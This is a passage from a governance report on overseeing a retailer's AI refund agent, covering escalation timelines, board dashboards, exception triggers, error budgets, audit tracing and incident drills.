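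The two targets are weaker. As in the fraud test described earlier, precision does not measure how many cases the agent failed to escalate, and nearly half the patients could wait for hours while the median wait stayed at 15 minutes. A hospital would also need to review a sample of the cases that the agent called routine.

The card also lets a remote clinic override a rule for up to 12 hours if two people approve and record a callback reference. The retailer could allow similar temporary exceptions when an engineer needs a looser threshold in the middle of the night, because an exception that expires automatically can't become the new rule unnoticed.

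Mavračić's card is a sandbox example and gives no evidence from patients for its thresholds. It shows that one file can hold these rules, but not that the thresholds are safe.

### A stalled anchor, hour by hour

Suppose the anchoring fault described earlier happens on a Tuesday. One of the retailer's two log servers stops sending records at 09:00, but the anchoring job keeps reporting success.

| Time | Anchor freshness | Who acts |
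|---|---:|---|
| 10:30 | 1.5 hours | An alarm alerts the on-call engineer, who may pause the refund agent |
| 11:30 | 2.5 hours | The engineer has not fixed the fault within an hour, so calls the head of payments, who holds large refunds and lets ordinary ones continue |
| 15:00 | 6 hours | The fault exceeds the board's limit, and the head of payments tells the risk officer |
| 15:40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | The risk officer confirms the breach and starts comparing the log with the payment system |
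| 16:30 | 7.5 hours | The risk officer tells the chief operating officer |
| 18:00 | 9 hours | The engineer restores the connection, and a verified anchor covers the waiting records |

The engineer, the head of payments, the risk officer and the chief operating officer can each stop the agent alone. Restarting it takes both the head of payments and the risk officer, so the person under most pressure to resume refunds can't decide alone. *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?* (Lu, 2026) advises boards to ask for the name of the person who can stop a high-profile launch, and when that person last used the power. Boards can ask the same about an agent that is already running.

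Nobody stops the agent on this Tuesday because the gate still checks every refund, and a full stop would leave staff with about 1,430 requests a day when they can properly review only 130. Holding the large refunds delays about 29 customers. If the gate had failed, the engineer should have stopped the agent at once.

The new anchor at 18:00 doesn't rule out edits to the records earlier in the day, so the risk officer still has to finish the comparison with the payment system even though the dashboard is green again.

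Exceeding the six-hour limit puts the fault in the next regular board report. The chair of the board committee would hear about it before the next meeting if any of these things happened:

- Nobody could explain a difference between the log and the payment system within a day.
- The agent kept paying refunds after 24 hours without log protection.
- Confirmed losses passed the $20,000 tolerance.
- Someone had altered a record or switched off the alarm.

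Directors should approve this list themselves, because some boards may want to hear immediately about every breach of a limit they set.

An alert about an altered record also needs a different route from one about a stalled job. If it goes only to the engineer who made the change, it may go no further. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a class of severe alerts that skip the usual layers and go straight to the accountable executive. The idea comes from the cybernetician Stafford Beer, who wanted to stop bad news from being softened as it passed up a hierarchy. The retailer could send every unexplained mismatch to the engineer, the risk officer and the chief operating officer at once. It should keep the list of such alerts short, or executives will start to ignore them.

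### A spike that stays with operators

The refund agent's duplicate check normally fails about 13 times a day, and the engineers have set an alert at 24. The following Monday, the count reaches 24 by 10:20.

The on-call engineer finds that nearly all the failures came through the retailer's website, where an update that morning made the refund form send some requests twice. The gate blocked the duplicates, and the payment system's records show that no customer received two refunds. The engineer reverses the update at 11:05. The day ends with 83 duplicate failures, which raise the 28-day failure rate from 0.90% to about 1.07%.

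The engineer records the cause and doesn't call anyone. The control worked, no money went out wrongly and the repair took less than an hour. If engineers reported every spike like this, the risk officer would have less time for serious faults.

The head of payments will still see the entry in the weekly review. One faulty update is a small matter, but a third in two months would suggest that the web team doesn't test its changes properly. If even one payment had been duplicated, the engineer would have had to tell the head of payments that day.

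### Should directors have a live dashboard?

Advisers to boards increasingly argue that quarterly reports are too slow for AI. EY's *APRA's AI governance wake-up call for financial services leaders* states that board cycles no longer suit AI risks, which can emerge and be exploited almost in real time, and calls for continuous visibility and faster escalation. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)* argues that the technology moves faster than any quarterly schedule. IMD's *Three ways artificial intelligence is transforming boards* favours dashboards with up-to-date risk information, so that directors can see risks between quarterly reports.

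EY presents its view as a reading of APRA's letter. APRA does want continuous monitoring within the firm and clear triggers for timely action, but it doesn't ask for live screens for directors. EY also sells AI assurance and help with board reporting.

Fast risks need people on duty who have the power to act, or software that limits the agent automatically. An agent can do a lot of damage in a quarter, as the advisers say, but a director who saw the anchoring alarm at 10:30 could do little except phone the chief executive, who would phone the head of payments. The engineer would already be working on the problem.

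Telukunta and colleagues propose such a limit, called an error budget:

error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

With a target of 99.9%, the refund agent could make 40 errors in 40,000 decisions. As the agent used up this error budget, the software would gradually reduce what it could do without review. However, the budget counts only errors that someone has found. The retailer has confirmed 40 wrongful refunds, but its sample suggests there were about 190.

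Live dashboards could also draw directors into running the company. A director who asks about Monday's duplicate failures takes up an engineer's time, and managers may start waiting for the board's opinion before they act. The IIA's previous model allowed boards to be more or less "hands on", so no single limit suits every board. Still, directors who help choose a threshold will find it harder to judge managers for that choice later.

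False alarms would add to the problem. If the board had live versions of eight metrics for each of the retailer's five AI systems, and each metric had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, directors would get about 11 false alarms every 28 days and would probably stop checking alarms before a real one came.

Directors who see only what managers write depend on those managers to be frank. Reducing that dependence, more than speed, is the best argument for live data. But a live screen that draws on the same log as the managers' reports has the same gaps, and directors may get more from a second source. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) describes dashboards that combine findings from managers, risk specialists and internal auditors. A director could then see that the head of payments rated log protection as good while the auditors did not. In a survey of nearly 2,000 risk,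 audit and compliance professionals that the IIA cites, 60% of organizations had not started to integrate this work or were at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature effort.

### Triggers as a middle course

A company can keep its quarterly reports and add exception reports, which go to the board committee only when a listed event occurs. The table tests this arrangement on the retailer's examples, assuming that the credit-limit agent's losses build up evenly within each 28-day period.

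| Event | Quarterly report only | Live dashboard | Exceptional report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-limit losses of $180,000, $280,000 and $400,000 in successive periods | Day 84, after $860,000 | From the first recorded loss | About day 23, at $150,000 |
| Nine-hour anchoring fault | Next meeting | Same morning | Next meeting, unless a serious event follows |
| Spike in duplicate failures | Not reported | Same morning | Not reported |
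| Wrongful refunds that nobody has noticed | After a sample review | Not visible | After a sample review |

The trigger is most useful for the credit-limit agent, because directors would hear about its losses two months before their meeting, when they could still prevent most of them. A live dashboard would show the losses slightly earlier, but also the duplicate spike and every other small fault. Neither approach reveals the unnoticed refunds, because no record marks them as wrong until someone reviews a sample.

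The retailer should base this trigger on the estimated loss, because one based only on actual defaults would come much too late.

Triggers also miss problems that stay just below a limit. An agent that loses $19,000 every 28 days never exceeds a tolerance of $20,000, yet it costs the retailer almost $250,000 a year. The board could add a yearly limit. Other harms may not be on the list, so the risk officer and the head of internal audit should be free to contact the committee chair about anything they consider serious.

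The number of exceptional reports is also worth tracking. If the committee gets one every week, the triggers are too sensitive or the company has serious problems. If it gets none for two years, the controls may be excellent, or staff may have stopped sending the reports.

### How the chain fails

Bad news often gets milder as it moves up an organization. An engineer might write that 480 refunds went out without log protection and that nobody yet knows whether anyone changed them. The head of payments shortens this to "anchoring was delayed for part of Tuesday", and the executive summary mentions "a minor logging issue, now resolved". Each version is defensible, but the last omits that staff have not finished comparing the refunds with the payment system. Combining figures can also hide a problem, as happened when BP's senior managers stopped seeing results for individual refineries such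 as Texas City.

Some problems never enter the chain. Lu reports that, in a continuing survey of 533 AI practitioners in four countries, people often notice issues early, but companies leave the issues to be "managed sideways" instead of formally raised. Lu gives no percentages, so it is unclear how common this is. Lu suggests a protected way to raise concerns, with a deadline for reviewing each one. Lu also warns against putting responsible AI under the executive who has to meet AI growth targets. For the same reason, the retailer's risk officer should not report to the head of payments.

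An AI system that nobody has connected to a dashboard can't trigger an alarm. Lu notes that many executive teams can't list all the models they rely on, particularly when suppliers and business units add them quietly. The retailer measures losses for three of its five known AI systems, and there may be a sixth in software that a department bought last year. A board report that shows three green lines should therefore also list the two systems without loss figures.

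Old data can make a failed check look healthy. If the program that compares the log with its anchors crashes on 3 March and the dashboard keeps its last result, it will still show zero mismatches, in green, on 20 March. Each figure should show the time of its newest data and turn grey once that data is older than an agreed limit. A rate that falls to zero can also indicate a fault. In the invented fleet that Darapaneni and colleagues describe, the system refuses about 1.2% of actions because an agent tries to pass on more authority than it has. They point out that if this rate fell to zero, the check would probably have stopped running.

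Every agent can also look healthy while the group causes harm. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario that combines several known kinds of failure. One agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and writes this in a shared record. Other agents read the record and lock accounts. Staff receive thousands of reports that each look plausible, while the dashboards show every agent working normally. A count of locked accounts across the whole company would reveal the problem sooner than a status indicator for each agent.

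Vendors' figures need their own label because a vendor may not know how its product performs at the retailer. APRA found little evidence that firms' contracts specifically covered audit rights, model changes or incident notification. A vendor with no contractual duty to report incidents may legally say nothing about a fault, and the retailer's dashboard will then continue to show normal performance.

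### Testing the chain

Internal auditors can trace one number in the board report back to its records. The retailer's report lists $14,000 in confirmed losses from wrongful refunds. The auditors ask for the list of 40 refunds, find each one in the log and the payment system, and check the average cost of $350. They also note who changed the figure before it reached the board, and why.

This would reveal errors in the 40 refunds but not refunds missing from the list. The auditors therefore also pick 20 wrongful refunds from customer complaints and bank records and check whether all 20 are on the list. If four are missing, the confirmed loss figure is probably too low.

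Darapaneni and colleagues propose measuring how long staff need to answer eight set questions about a sampled action, with a target of less than an hour. If the retailer needs three weeks to explain one refund, its directors can't expect quick answers in a crisis.

Tracing shows whether a number is right, but not whether people would pass on bad news in time. To test that, the auditors can plant an incident and follow it upward, much as the retailer plants bad refunds to test its reviewers. They feed a false freshness reading into the alarm system while the real anchoring continues. Only the head of internal audit and the committee chair know about the test. These results are invented:

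| Recipient | Deadline | Heard at | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | 10:30 | 10:31 | No verified anchor since 09:00 |
| Head of payments | 11:30 | 11:50 | Records unprotected since 09:00, cause unknown |
| Risk officer | Same day | 17:40 | Anchoring delayed, repair under way |
| Chief operating officer | 19:40 | 09:15 the next day | Minor logging issue |

The alarm worked almost perfectly, and the engineer was only 20 minutes late. The serious delay came between the risk officer and the chief operating officer, who was told more than 13 hours after the deadline, in a message that no longer mentioned unprotected records. The auditors should compare the wording at each step as well as the times, because a prompt message is little use if it leaves out the danger.

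The auditors must end the test before anyone refuses real refunds or informs a regulator. They should not use it to catch individuals out. If the risk officer was in a meeting all afternoon and had no deputy, the retailer needs to appoint one.

Telukunta and colleagues recommend testing the power to override or stop agents in quarterly drills and recording the times. Four successful drills in a year are only weak evidence that the process works, because a process that failed half the time would still pass all four in about one year out of 16. Some drills should take place at night or on a public holiday, when the usual people are away.

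Mavračić suggests a complementary software test. A test system reads the same Policy Card as the live agent and receives artificial cases, and testers check that it allows, blocks or escalates each one correctly and keeps the required evidence. For the refund agent, the cases could include a refund above the limit and a request made with expired authority. This would test the gate but not the people who have to respond to it.

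A drill should also measure how long it takes to stop payments on a copy of the system. The maximum exposure of $72,000 in the board report assumes that stopping them takes six hours. If the drill shows that it takes nine hours on a Sunday, the maximum rises to $108,000, which is above the board's tolerance of $100,000.
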